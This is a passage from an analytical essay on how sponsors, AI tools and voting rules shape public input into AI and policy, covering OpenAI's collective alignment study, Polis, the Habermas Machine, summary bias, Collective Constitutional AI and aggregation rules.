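To find out whether the public agreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

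The 80% figure is hard to interpret. It measures how far people agreed with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI accepts that another model might read it differently. The company also thinks the judge's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. If so, some of the agreement may come from what the judge had learned about people's preferences rather than from what the Spec says.

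The mix of prompts also affects the overall agreement rate. Suppose people agree with the judge 90% of the time about honesty and 60% of the time about political speech. Two honesty prompts for every political one would give an average of 80%, and the opposite mix would give 70%. OpenAI lists its choice of prompts among the study's limitations.

The company tried two ways of turning the rankings into changes to the Spec. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that made the judge agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

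OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits, while the researchers kept revising them. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. It also said that changes higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the rules with the most authority.

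LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, describes some of the outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, a change it could fit within its existing principles. It refused to allow more tailored political content, despite substantial support from participants, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred that pending more research and product work.

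### The right to refuse

OpenAI had decent reasons for keeping the final decision. Participants judged one prompt at a time, and someone who likes a persuasive message to a single voter can't tell from that example what would happen if a campaign ordered a million of them. Participants also didn't have to weigh one principle against another, such as adults' freedom to read erotica against the safety of children. The sample was small and excluded people who don't read English, so a binding vote would have given about 1,000 unrepresentative people authority over everyone else.

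However, the first two problems came from OpenAI's own design. The format left out the risk of mass targeting, which the company later gave as its reason for rejecting the answer. OpenAI could have explained that risk to the same people and asked them again. If they had changed their minds, it would have had their support for the restriction, and if not, it would have had to reject an informed opinion, which is harder to justify. OpenAI does say that future work should give people more context and more time to deliberate.

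Whether this was capture depends on whether we count the participants' rankings or the Spec as the result. OpenAI published the rankings data, so anyone can see where the company went against the participants. The Spec fails the undo test on this point, because a company with different views on political persuasion might have accepted the proposal that OpenAI refused. The refusal was public, but the participants cannot reverse it.

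The published refusals may also understate OpenAI's influence, for the reason Bachrach and Baratz gave. This round considered only preferences that participants broadly shared, and the researchers worked closely with the reviewers while revising the proposals. A researcher who expects an objection may soften a proposal before anyone rejects it, so the objection never appears among the published refusals.

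A follow-up study did not report any change to the Spec. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the criteria from the 2025 study into a way of scoring answers. They then asked 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the first study, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores therefore reflect something about what people want, but OpenAI would still have to decide what to do with them.

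OpenAI's later accounts leave little doubt that the company decides what the Model Spec says. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several things that prompt updates, and the company credits it with many changes since 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version built around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that it writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct its models. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found the order of authority fundamentally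 unchanged.

Governments also pick and choose among proposals. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities and found that local governments were more likely to carry out those that cost little and did not challenge what they were already doing. Some of this is prudence, since a cheap proposal is easier to carry out whoever suggested it. But a sponsor that adopts only the convenient proposals can truthfully claim to have acted on public input even though the consultation hardly changed its plans.

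Wichers thinks it is good when politicians keep the final judgement. Team Mirai's chatbot helped the party notice voters who doubted the tax cuts other parties were promising. The party decided to represent them, and the electorate could then reward or punish that decision. The party won 11 seats. A council that ignores its own consultation also has to face an election eventually.

The participants in OpenAI's study have no such vote. They can switch to another company's model, but that doesn't change how OpenAI's models treat everyone else. So the argument for letting a sponsor overrule the public is weaker for a company than for an elected government, even when the company's reasons are just as good.

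### Letting participants submit statements

One remedy is to let participants write part of the agenda. Wichers credits Polis with largely removing the selection problem this way, although its software still determines which statements stand out in the results.

A participant's idea can win supporters only if other people see it. Hitzig and colleagues report that in OpenAI's study, participants did not see the criteria others had written, and each of those criteria was rated only by its author. One of the study's two scoring methods multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion with 16 ratings therefore counts twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same average.

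Polis shows new statements to other participants, using a weighting formula that favours these statements. All else being equal, a statement with no votes is 36 times as likely to be shown next as one with 20 votes. This partly compensates for a statement's late arrival, but it doesn't reach participants who have already left.

The sponsor also keeps a good deal of control through the opening statements and moderation. Anthropic used both in its Collective Constitutional AI project, which gathered public views through Polis on rules for an AI model.

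Suppose a council asks residents which of two routes a new bypass should take. On a fixed survey, people who don't want a bypass can only pick a route or not respond. On Polis, one of them can submit "We should not build it at all". If the moderator approves the statement and most people agree with it, the result is awkward for the council, but the council can still reply that the decision to build was never part of the consultation. Submitting statements lets people add a missing answer, but Dahl's criterion would require that they could also change the question. Some permanent citizens' assemblies, such as the one in German-speaking Belgium, choose their own topics.

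If the moderator rejects the statement, the other residents never learn that anybody proposed it. The council could at least publish the rejected statements with a reason for each, except those that are abusive or reveal private information.

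## How wording and summaries shape what people agree to

A designer who has no control over the options can still influence a choice through framing, which means changing the wording of a question, option or summary while keeping its substance the same. In a vote on a bypass, leaving "build nothing" off the ballot is agenda power, whereas framing would be listing that option as "abandon the bypass".

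The standard demonstration dates from 1981, when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% took the certain option. Saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die, so the wording alone seems to have moved support by 50 percentage points. Some psychologists suspect that readers take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two descriptions are not quite equivalent.

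Framing effects are often weaker than this. The political scientist James Druckman reported in 2004 that they shrank or disappeared when people also saw the opposite description, or discussed the problem with others who had read a different one. A tool that keeps participants apart, as the Habermas Machine does, removes the protection that discussion gives.

### Where an AI tool does the wording

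An AI tool can frame a decision in the text that participants react to and in the summary that decision-makers read.

Participants also react to the wording of the question itself. Palomo Hernández points to a sample question about whether to "further" increase taxes on corporations, which DeepMind's researchers wrote for their question generator. The word can suggest that these taxes have already gone up a lot. A generator that learns from such examples may repeat the slant in thousands of new questions.

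Wording also matters in the statements that a tool drafts. The Habermas Machine picks from many candidate statements by predicting how much members will agree with each, so it favours wordings that people will accept. Suppose two candidates both propose a trial of voting at 16 in local elections. One describes it as a way to give young taxpayers a say, and the other as a first step towards lowering the national voting age. In a group with several doubters, the first would probably win, although the policy is the same.

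Human mediators also look for wording that both sides can sign. This wording is useful if it helps people notice that they already agree. But if it distracts them from a consequence they would have objected to, they have agreed to less than the vote suggests. One way to find out which has happened is to rewrite the winning statement in plain or even unfriendly terms, without changing its content, and ask the group again.

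A summary changes how people's opinions are described, but not the opinions themselves. If 60% of residents oppose a road and 40% want it, "most residents opposed the road" and "residents were divided" are both accurate, but a minister might act differently depending on which one they read. Leaving a view out is close to agenda power, because it affects which answers anyone acts on.

### Whose views the summaries leave out

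*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of how well language models summarise public opinion. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated an AI-written summary, including how well it reflected their view. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, which scored summaries from 18 language models.

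The summaries were less representative of people who believed they held minority views. For two of the questions, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well. The gap was as large as 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about two thirds of a point on the raters' five-point scale) on whether tariffs would help or harm the country, and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. Across all ten questions, these scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, compared with a difference of about 0.001 for opinions picked at random.

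These gaps are modest, and some are a normal result of summarising. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary for a minister can probably leave it out. A view held by 10% of people might also get 10% of the words and still seem poorly covered to those who hold it. The scores don't show whether such a view was covered proportionately or neglected. The judge model is also imperfect. Its scores correlated with people's own ratings at about 0.48, though the best general-purpose model reached only about 0.20.

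The paper's introduction lists order bias among the problems it identifies. But in the detailed test, which used two models and lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, a comment's place in the list had no consistent effect on how well the summary covered it.

Order did matter in summaries of European Parliament debates. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) had five models summarise 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. The study needed a measure that would detect when a summary credited an opinion to the wrong person. In its invented example, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money and Ringo would rather buy pastries. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72 on a standard measure, while an accurate paraphrase scored only 0.62. The researchers therefore had another model reconstruct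 what each speaker had said from the summary alone, and compared the result with the original. On this measure, the swapped summary scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56.

When a model summarised a whole debate in one go, speakers in the middle tended to get the worst coverage. The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while two small open models, Gemma3 and Phi-4, favoured those at the end and left out many of the middle speakers. GPT-5 showed the least bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order, so a sponsor who cites such an instruction as a safeguard has given little evidence that the summary is balanced.

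Changing the procedure worked better. In hierarchical summarising, the model first summarises each speech separately under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. It then summarises the material under each heading across all the speeches and combines the results into a final text. This greatly reduced the effect of speaking order in every model. A shorter version, which went straight from the individual speeches to the final text, was less reliable. Judging by the published coefficients, it deepened the dip in the middle for the two small models.

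Even with hierarchical summarising, speakers of less widely written languages still got less faithful coverage, including when the models worked from official English translations. However, the study had few speeches in the rarest languages, and translation may have lost some meaning before the models saw the text. Left-of-centre parties also got fuller coverage in the Claude models' summaries, and in Phi-4's once hierarchical summarising had stopped it from ignoring so many speakers. This difference arose mostly because the models left out more of what the other parties said, rather than misstating it.

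The two studies may disagree about the effect of order because they used different models and measured different things. The parliamentary summaries had to credit long speeches to named people, while the opinion study measured only whether the summary reflected a short anonymous comment. An operator therefore can't assume that order is harmless, and in a consultation the operator often decides the order in which comments reach the model. Someone who knew that a model favoured early comments could put the convenient ones first. Outsiders could detect the effect by shuffling the comments and running the summary again, but only if they had access to the comments.

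### When AI agents join the conversation

AI can also influence wording by taking part in a discussion. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game in which 24 players had to find a common way to describe an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired players at random. Each player wrote a description, then saw their partner's and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers replaced varying numbers of the human players with AI agents.

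| AI agents among the 24 players | Strength of the final consensus | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 8% higher than with no agents | Agents, though the difference was not significant |
| 8 (33.3%) | 23% lower | Humans |
| 12 (50%) | 14.5% lower | Humans |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | Humans |

When agents made up a third of the group, humans adapted to the agents' language more than the agents adapted to theirs. This was the lowest share at which this happened, but the researchers tested no shares between 12.5% and 33.3%, so the turning point could be lower. With only three agents, humans still adapted to the agents' language, but less than the agents adapted to theirs.

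Groups with 3 agents and groups with 18 agreed about equally strongly, but on different kinds of description. People in groups with few agents settled on descriptions like "a sitting rabbit", while those in groups with many agents listed triangles and squares. The humans in groups with more agents also agreed less with the final description, even though they had helped produce it.

Chen and colleagues think agents built on the same model have so much influence because they start with similar wording and change it little from round to round. Their next test was much like having a different designer set up the agents. With eight agents in the group, they told the agents to stick more firmly to their own expressions. By their measure, this more than doubled the agents' influence over the ideas in the final description relative to their influence over its vocabulary. Telling the agents to adopt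 more of their partners' wording cut this relative influence by 43%. Players who saw only the agents' descriptions would have had trouble telling which instruction the agents had been given.

The one-third figure is not a reliable guide to politics. People rarely have strong feelings about abstract shapes, the score gave players a reason to match each other, and all the agents came from one family of models. People who care about a tax or a war would presumably keep their own wording longer. The mechanism is more likely to carry over than the number. On a site like Habermolt, where agents write the opinions, or on any platform where most people let the same assistant draft their comments, the model could supply a common vocabulary before anyone has tried to agree.

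### Does the Habermas Machine treat minorities fairly?

Participants using the Habermas Machine react to a group statement, which a sponsor could also read as a summary of their views. The machine's developers present considerable evidence that it does not simply side with the majority.

Participants modestly preferred the machine's statements to those of amateur human mediators. The machine's were longer, averaging about 126 words compared with 105, but Tessler and colleagues found that people still endorsed them more strongly after allowing for length. A separate group of 155 outsiders rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority, so the evidence that the machine writes better than an amateur is stronger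 than the evidence that it is fairer.

The makers' best evidence on fairness comes from measuring the statements directly. They used software to turn each opinion and statement into numbers that represent its meaning, and placed them on a line from disagreeing to agreeing. They then estimated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the members sent in critiques, this rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinion is at +1 and the minority's at −1, the revision would move the statement closer to the middle, from 0.42 to 0.28. The majority does not seem to have minded this shift, since people generally preferred the revised statements.

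However, a statement can be near the middle because it reports both sides' reasons or because it is vague, and the weight doesn't show which. The groups had about five members, so the minority was only one or two people, and each wrote a critique that the machine used. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables' statements in stages that anyone can inspect.

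The process also changed people's minds. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points, but it did not change in a comparison group that only read and rated each other's opinions. In the virtual citizens' assembly, separate groups sometimes moved in the same direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

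When separate groups read statements from the same model and then shift the same way, they may have found the same arguments convincing, or the model may have nudged them. The researchers tested this by checking whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the statements they read leaned that way. The estimated link was positive but not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a nudge. The test also considered only which side a statement leaned towards, so it would miss a model that stated both positions evenly but wrote better arguments for one.

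### Is aiming for agreement a political choice?

The machine's critics object mainly to its goal, so even perfectly balanced statements would not satisfy them. Palomo Hernández objects that the machine can only end in agreement, and holds that a deliberation can succeed without agreement. He also thinks the machine's makers have misread Habermas, who asks people to be open to agreement but does not expect them to reach it, and who wants every result to remain open to challenge.

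Wichers bases a similar criticism on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict in ways that no argument can resolve. If Berlin is right, the job of politics is to manage such conflicts openly and let the losers try again. Anyone who builds a system to maximise agreement has already chosen agreement as the aim, which Wichers regards as a political act. Better training would not remove that choice, because any such system has to optimise for something.

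In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that participants who believe AI-written statements are neutral may examine them less critically. He also criticizes the DeepMind experiments for not measuring whether people came to trust or respect each other more. The members of a group could all accept a statement and still be as hostile to each other as before.

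Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record both agreement and disagreement within the group, and that people may endorse it because they think it describes the disagreement fairly. The researchers also regard the statements as proposals for people to discuss and then accept or reject.

This is a good answer to the claim that the machine can only produce false harmony, but it doesn't fully answer Wichers. The machine may report a disagreement, but only if it predicts that people will endorse that report more than the alternatives. A vague sentence about fairness could easily beat an accurate account of why the group is split. But Wichers's argument applies to any committee that has to produce a joint text. A designer who chose to highlight conflict would also be making a political choice, and some groups, such as neighbours who share a leaking roof, do need to agree on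 something.

### What evidence could settle

Experiments can test Sætra's worry about scrutiny. He suggests checking whether people judge identical statements differently when they come from a machine. Researchers could give everyone the same statement with a hidden flaw, such as a missing minority view, and tell some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. They could then count how many in each group notice the flaw. The result isn't obvious from earlier experiments. Participants in the DeepMind experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, and they still sent in critiques that changed them. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people were less willing to adopt wording they believed came from an AI, except in groups where agents were the large majority. Some people may trust a machine too much, while others may reject its wording without considering it.

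Researchers could also use a version of the swap test to check whether the model's wording nudges people, by varying the model or its instructions and comparing where opinions end up. If support for easier asylum rose by 12 points whichever model wrote the text, it would be hard to attribute the shift to one designer's framing.

Researchers could fairly easily test how often the machine's output hides a real disagreement. The final vote could let each group say that its members do not share a position and briefly explain why. The critics' concern would apply to few groups if hardly any chose this option, but if a third did, the reported endorsement would partly reflect the lack of an alternative.

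Experiments can't determine whether a group should want agreement. A town that has to set a budget by Friday might reasonably settle for a statement everyone can accept, while a party choosing its principles might prefer to know exactly where its members disagree. The designer could let members choose at the start between a joint statement, a list of their disagreements and a vote, though someone would still have to word that question, and the wording could affect their choice.

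## How the rule for combining views can decide the result

Participants can accept a question and its wording and still answer differently, so a steering tool needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual views or votes into one result. *Making Voting Equitable* (Malkevitch, 2022) describes a proof by the mathematician Kenneth May that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets a few simple conditions of fairness. With three or more options, several rules look fair, and they can produce different winners.

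### Five winners from one set of ballots

Suppose 55 residents rank five plans for an empty building:

| Residents | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

The rankings come from a classroom example at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Five common rules each give a different winner:

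| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: most first choices | A 18, B 12, C 10, D 9, E 6 | A |
| Two-candidate runoff: the top two on first choices face each other | B beats A by 37 to 18 | B |
| Instant runoff: the plan with the fewest first choices drops out, and the count repeats | E, D and B drop out in turn, then C beats A by 37 to 18 | C |
| Borda: four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on down to none | D 136, E 134, C 107, B 101, A 72 | D |
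| Pairwise majority: the plan that beats every other head to head | E beats D by 28 to 27, B by 33 to 22, C by 36 to 19 and A by 37 to 18 | E |

In the instant runoff, E drops out first. Four of its six ballots move to B and two move to C. D drops out next and all nine of its ballots move to C, which leaves C with 21, A with 18 and B with 16. B then drops out, and its ballots also move to C.

In head-to-head majority votes, the residents rank the options E, D, C, B, A, with no cycle. This is the reverse of the order by number of first choices.

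The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* points out that each of these rules has an appealing explanation. Plurality picks the plan that is the first choice of the most people, Borda the one that people place highest on average, and pairwise majority the one that no majority would swap for another. A's victory is the hardest to defend, since 37 of the 55 residents put it last, but somebody could also object to E because it is the favourite of only six. A designer who saw the ballots before choosing the rule could get any of the five plans chosen and give the residents a sensible reason for it.

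The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would choose E, because the method always picks an option that beats all the others head to head if there is one. Felsenthal (2010) counts it as a paradox when a voting rule fails to pick such an option, and the other four rules all fail to pick E.

Examples like this one are built to make the rules disagree, and real votes often give a designer less room to change the result by choosing the rule. Low and colleagues recounted the rankings from ten Habermolt deliberations using Bradley–Terry instead of Schulze. Bradley–Terry estimates each statement's strength from how often agents ranked it above the others. Two AI judges then compared each method's winners with a plain AI-written summary, from the point of view of each agent's user. One judge preferred the Schulze winners to the summary 62% of the time and the Bradley–Terry winners 57%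 of the time. The other judge's figures were 93% and 88%.

Instructions made more difference than the voting rule. When the researchers told the model summarising the opinions to be specific, one judge's score for how easily a policymaker could act on the summary rose from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5, and the other's rose from 1.4 to 2.9. Ten deliberations are too few for a firm conclusion, but a designer who wanted to influence Habermolt would probably have more effect by changing the prompt than by changing the voting rule.

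An aggregation rule also includes details that few people would consider part of it. When somebody adds a statement to an ongoing Habermolt deliberation, the software inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. If it put new statements at the bottom instead, early ones would be much harder to beat.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

A designer might hope to end the argument by finding a rule without faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid all of a short list of them. His theorem concerns rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce one ranking for the group, without cycles. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

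1. It works whatever rankings people submit.
2. If everybody prefers X to Y, the group's ranking puts X above Y.
3. Whether the group ranks X above Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y, and not on where they put anything else.
4. There is no one person whose preferences always become the group's.

Most familiar rules break the condition about X and Y. A closely related test, which the Wisconsin example includes, is to remove a losing option and see whether the winner changes. Suppose the owner of the building withdraws plan C, and nobody changes their mind about the other four. Under plurality, C's ten supporters move to B, which now beats A by 22 to 18. Under Borda, D leads E by 136 to 134 with C on the list, but E leads D by 98 to 93 without it. A designer who uses Borda can sometimes change the winner by adding or removing a plan that had no chance of winning, so power over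 the rule and power over the agenda reinforce each other. Pairwise majority does compare X and Y on their own, but its results can form a cycle, and then it gives no ranking.

The theorem shows that every rule fails for some possible set of rankings, though such a set may rarely occur in practice. Pairwise majority, for example, gives a consistent order for the 55 ballots. The theorem doesn't imply that group decisions are arbitrary or that all voting rules are equally bad, although people sometimes read it that way. It also doesn't apply to rules that add up ratings instead of using rankings, but using those rules requires assuming that a 7 from one person means the same as a 7 from another.

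The theorem means that a designer cannot defend a rule by claiming that it has every desirable property and so involved no choice. It does not show whether that choice reflected the designer's own views.

### Rewarding agreement across groups

A group with 65% of the participants can win every vote under simple majority. Bridging rules try to prevent this by rewarding support across opposed groups rather than total support. Community Notes uses one, and so does Polis. The Polis version, group-aware consensus, multiplies together the rates at which the opinion groups agree with a statement:

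GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × … × P(agree | group k, s)

Here s is the statement, k is the number of groups, and P(agree | group 1, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group 1 would vote "agree" on it. The score runs from 0 to 1. If one group never agrees, the score is 0 however much the other groups like the statement. A "pass" vote doesn't count as agreement, so it lowers the score just as a "disagree" vote does.

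The groups are the clusters that Polis finds in the votes, and each one counts equally regardless of its size. A designer who divided people by age or region instead would get different scores from the same votes. If enough participants coordinated their votes to exploit the rule, the software might treat them as a separate group, which would give them something close to a veto.

### Collective Constitutional AI

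In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, used this rule to write principles for an AI model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI. A grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a written principle, and the training then encourages responses like the one picked. Anthropic's staff had compiled the list of principles, or constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) presents the project as a way to get principles from people outside the company.

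*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults took part. The organisers sought a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced a lot of nonsense. The filter made the data cleaner but excluded people who had paid no attention to AI, even though chatbots may affect them too.

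The organisers wrote 21 seed statements to show what a suitable rule looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the submissions, using criteria the organisers had set beforehand. It removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.

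The moderators removed some statements because of what they thought a constitution could do. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because new principles could not give the model a way to report anything. That was a reasonable technical point in 2023, but a moderator today might decide differently, since a model that can send emails could report a crime. Whoever proposed the rule was also expressing an opinion about whether an AI should inform on its users, and no other participant got to vote on it.

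The organisers then had to decide how many statements to keep. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, ranked the public's statements by group-aware consensus, and went down the list until they had 95 ideas from the public too. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. The median was 0.70, so slightly more than half of the statements were left out. The organisers wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length because they did not know whether the training would work otherwise. They could instead have matched the number of principles, which was 58, or kept every statement and given the higher-scoring ones more weight. If Anthropic's staff had written a longer constitution, more of the public's statements would have been included.

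Finally, the organisers merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions, which left 75 principles. For example, ten statements about bias and objectivity became four. Anthropic accepts that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have reflected majority opinion better, and is not sure it made the right choice.

Huang and colleagues doubt that the seed statements made much difference to the outcome. The list in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) mostly supports them. At least nine of the 21 seeds appear in it, some merged with participants' statements, which is about the same rate as for statements in general. However, at least five of the seven seeds that came from Anthropic's constitution were included. Seven is a small number, and some of these seeds, such as the one against torture and slavery, would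 have been popular whoever wrote them.

The public constitution shared roughly half of its ideas with Anthropic's, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. They found that the two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When they asked whether the moon landing was fake, this model explained the evidence and the other refused to answer. Anthropic thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

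The organisers told participants in the instructions that they would use the rules to "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". They did this with a research model, while Claude kept Anthropic's constitution. With the release of Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it adopted a new constitution that gives more reasons and relies less on rules. Fortune (2026) reports that the company expects this document to change too.

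### How a popular statement can miss the cut

Polis divided the participants into groups of 708 and 386. Suppose everybody in both groups votes on three statements:

| Agreement in the group of 708 | Agreement in the group of 386 | Overall agreement | Score | Above 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 89% | 0.70 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 70% | 100% | 81% | 0.70 | No |

The statement with the most support, at 89%, fails, while one with 86% passes. About 116 people do not agree with the first, all of them in the smaller group, while the roughly 153 who do not agree with the second are spread across both groups. The rule treats concentrated dissent as worse than scattered dissent. There is a good reason for this, since a statement that most of one group doubts may set the two sides against each other. But a participant who knew only that 89% of people agreed with a statement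 would be surprised to see it left out.

Each member of the smaller group also has more power. If everyone else agrees with a statement, 107 members of the smaller group can keep it out by disagreeing or passing, but it would take 197 members of the larger group to do the same.

The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If it had found three groups and 86% of each had agreed, the score would be 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.64, which is below the 0.723 cut-off, even though nobody's opinion of the statement had changed. If all groups agree at the same rate, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to reach the cut-off with two groups, 90% with three, and 94% with five, the most that Polis will look for.

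In this project the cut-off would have moved as well, because the organisers set it by counting ideas. The problem would be more serious for a council that used 0.723 as a fixed standard across consultations. The council could avoid the problem by taking the square root of the score for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on, which gives 0.86 in both cases.

The two groups add up to 1,094 people, but Huang and colleagues report 1,002 participants. Anthropic says its version of the chart with the groups shows the raw data, from before the researchers removed invalid participants, which probably explains the difference. The reported average of 34 votes per person also fits a larger number of people, since 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would average about 38 each. The final groups may therefore have been a little smaller than 708 and 386. This would slightly change the overall percentages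 in the table but not the scores, which don't depend on group size.

The rule also affected what kinds of principles were included in the public constitution. One seed statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed for lack of agreement across the groups, while "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" passed. So the public constitution was easy to agree on partly because it left out some of the hardest questions. A model trained on it will still get requests in which liberty and the common good conflict, and Huang and colleagues accept that they left such trade-offs to the model.

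There is no sign that Anthropic picked the rule or the cut-off to get particular principles. Most of the votes were lopsided, so a simple majority ranking would probably have kept many of the same statements. The organisers published the votes and their code, so anyone can work out which principles another rule would have produced.

### When nobody specifies a rule

The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI at least knew which rule they were using. Someone who pastes a group's preferences into a chatbot and asks for the best option implicitly leaves the choice of rule to the model.

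In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (August 2026), Du tested how three language models choose between rules for combining people's preferences. Each problem gave two people's ratings of five options. In one problem, the first person rated option C at 1 out of 10 and option D at 4, while the second rated C at 9 and D at 4. C has the higher total, 10 against 8, but D is better for the less happy person, because its lowest rating is 4 and C's is 1. The other three options did worse on both counts. Choosing the highest total and choosing the highest minimum rating are both well-established rules, and Du built 1,200 problems in which they lead to different choices. Half used random ratings and half used real film ratings.

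When nobody told the models how to combine the ratings, they usually recommended an option anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 93.3% of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 96.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 97.9%. But they favoured different options. The table shows how often they recommended the option with the highest total. Nearly all of their other recommendations were for the option that was better for the less happy person.

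| Model | No rule given, random ratings | No rule given, film ratings | Told to choose a rule, random ratings | Told to choose a rule, film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

Somebody who switched from GPT to Claude would therefore often get a different decision from the same ratings, and the recommendation alone would give them no reason to suspect it. Even when Du repeated 250 of the problems in identical words, GPT changed its answer 8% of the time, Qwen 10% and Claude 20.4%. So GPT tends to maximise totals and Claude tends to protect whoever is worse off, but neither does so as a fixed policy, and both tendencies shift with the data and the wording.

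A designer who knew about these tendencies could pick the model that suited their aims and describe it as a neutral assistant. The tendencies alone are not capture, and nothing in the results indicates that the companies intended them.

The problem is also easy to fix. When Du named the rule, all three models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. When the user told the models not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, they made a recommendation only once in 3,600 attempts. Nearly every time, they explained which option each rule would favour and asked the user to choose. They usually still made a recommendation when both people had the same favourite, so they were not simply refusing to help.

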